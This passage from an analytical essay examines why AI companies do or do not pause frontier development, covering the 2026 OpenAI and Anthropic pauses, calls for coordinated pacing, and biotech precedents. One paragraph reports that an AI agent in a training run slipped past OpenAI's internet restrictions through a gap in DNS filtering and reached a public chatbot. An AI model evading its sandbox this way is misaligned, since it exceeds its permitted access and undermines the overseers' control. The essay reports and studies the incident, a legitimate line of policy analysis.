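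OpenAI added a similar condition to its safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In the two-company game, these clauses amount to waiting only if the other company waits. That protects the careful company from the score of 0 and might deter a rival that doesn't want to start a race. But one careless developer could also free everyone else from their promises. It wouldn't have to be one of the leaders, as long as its model was dangerous enough.

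Testing times are weaker evidence of erosion. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts may be true. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, so testing times didn't keep falling, but nobody outside the company got close to six months again.

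The companies gave competition as their reason for changing these promises, which is good evidence that it matters. OpenAI still paused alone within six months after February 2026, so the changes did not mean that no company would do so.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
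| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

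In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its August measures to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

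The September pause also followed an incident in which an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company decided to abandon that training run and start a new one, and warned that it might have to pause again.

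ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the pause, so the company gave up 11 days of research on its best models but no current sales. It also had a selfish reason to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. In terms of the game, going ahead had become the worse choice whatever rivals did.

Anthropic's delay is a harder test of the race argument because the company says no incident caused it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) gives the stated aims as protecting the next model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It had also found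 and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The day before Amodei announced this, Google DeepMind had credited self-improving AI for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one close rival was still moving quickly.

Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price can move for many reasons, but a six-week delay evidently didn't alarm investors much.

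#### Fourteen days instead of 60 to 90

Amodei's November essay recommends waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times interprets the difference as a sign of pressure on the company from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor.

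Such a wait would set a company back by less than its full length, because staff could still use the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. A 14-day wait would then lose the company a little over two days of progress, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lose it 10 to 15. A company could probably accept a two-day loss even if its rivals didn't wait. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days in the short wait and 30 to 45 in the long one, which is much more to give up while rivals go ahead. The wait therefore sets a company back further as models get better at AI research, which is also when Amodei thinks waiting matters most.

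A voluntary pause is also hard for outsiders to check. Customers notice if a model comes out late, but only people inside Anthropic can tell whether anyone used it for research on day 10. Anthropic has agreed to let METR place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which should make cheating easier to detect. Until rivals accept the same arrangement, Anthropic can show that it is waiting but cannot check whether they are.

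### Calls to slow down together

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced a halt. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A pause can fail to start because of competition, but also because people don't know what they would do with the time.

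On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to the government instead of just asking their own employers to stop, which makes sense if they believed that a company acting alone would only fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thought companies might have to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable.

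Amodei's first essay followed days later. It proposes first placing evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree among themselves to limit the pace of AI, and finally seeking an agreement with other governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Global markets dipped the following Monday.

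These leaders may well have been sincere. In the two-company game, each company prefers that both wait, so it gives up nothing by supporting a pause that applies to everyone. Their support is therefore weak evidence that any of them would wait alone. Their support also makes a shared rule easier to pass, since the companies it would bind have already endorsed the idea.

A private agreement might also be illegal. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and judges might not accept safety as a defense. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly called for collective action by developers together with government measures that change their incentives.

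#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks thinks the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. He calls their campaign "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead. Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

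The charge has some merit. Karpf, who supports regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The investor Gavin Baker believed Amodei was sincere but thought the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. A rule requiring every developer to pay for resident evaluators would burden a small company much more than one with Anthropic's revenue.

But a wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and lets everyone else catch up. A limit on how fast any company may improve would freeze the leaders' lead. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against such a limit than against the kind of wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

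Distrust could still stop a pause that most companies want. Each company would need to trust the people who check on the others, and Olson reports that critics see too many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Olson also thinks China is unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown. American businesses that rely on cheap Chinese open models would probably resist restrictions on those models meant to protect the pause.

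#### Competing on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers the race argument by saying that competition can also raise standards. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that once a few had done so, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which lends his claim some support.

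Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy. To have influence, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to move faster and more carefully. The history of the frameworks also supports that doubt. Rivals copied Anthropic's policy when doing so required little sacrifice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises as the models became more capable and more valuable. Recruits and customers can probably persuade a company to publish a safety policy or admit an evaluator, but they are less likely to persuade it to give up $2 billion.

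### Voluntary restraint in biology and food

Scientists have managed a voluntary pause before. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

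Several things made this pause easier than an AI pause would be. The field was small, and some of the people who signed the letter had the most to gain from the experiments. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted about seven months before a meeting to reconsider it. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing funding as well as reputation. Nobody had a product to sell yet, and Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, didn't start until 1976.

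Compliance got worse when being first began to matter more. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing others to clone the insulin gene and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. Although this was only one laboratory, and it breached the guidelines rather than the earlier pause, the case fits the race argument well.

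Genetically modified food is a better test, since large companies sell it for profit. Under a 1992 policy, developers can consult the FDA before they market food from a new modified plant, but they usually don't have to. The company sends a summary of its safety data, and when the FDA has no more questions, it sends a letter saying so. The letter is not an approval. Companies have completed well over 150 consultations. In 2001 the FDA said that, as far as it knew, developers had consulted it on every such food on the American market.

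Notifying the FDA before selling a modified crop is voluntary, but companies face some legal and commercial pressure to do it. The FDA can remove unsafe food from sale, and in 2001 it proposed requiring notice at least 120 days before marketing. It never finished that rule, perhaps because companies were already complying. Food manufacturers and grain traders also don't want a crop that regulators might later question. They saw the risk in 2000, when StarLink, a modified corn allowed only in animal feed, turned up in taco shells and set off recalls of hundreds of products.

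A seed company also loses less by waiting. It spends years developing a plant and testing it in fields, and the consultation can run alongside that work, so P in the added-delay formula is very large. A company that misses a planting season loses a year of sales, but it knows the date long in advance. AI developers have weeks of preparation left instead of years, and their customers can switch to another model in an afternoon.

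Voluntary safety schemes in two American industries suggest that the threat of enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties, while the chemical scheme had no such backing. Evaluators inside AI companies are so far closer to the chemical scheme, because no regulator has to act on what they find.
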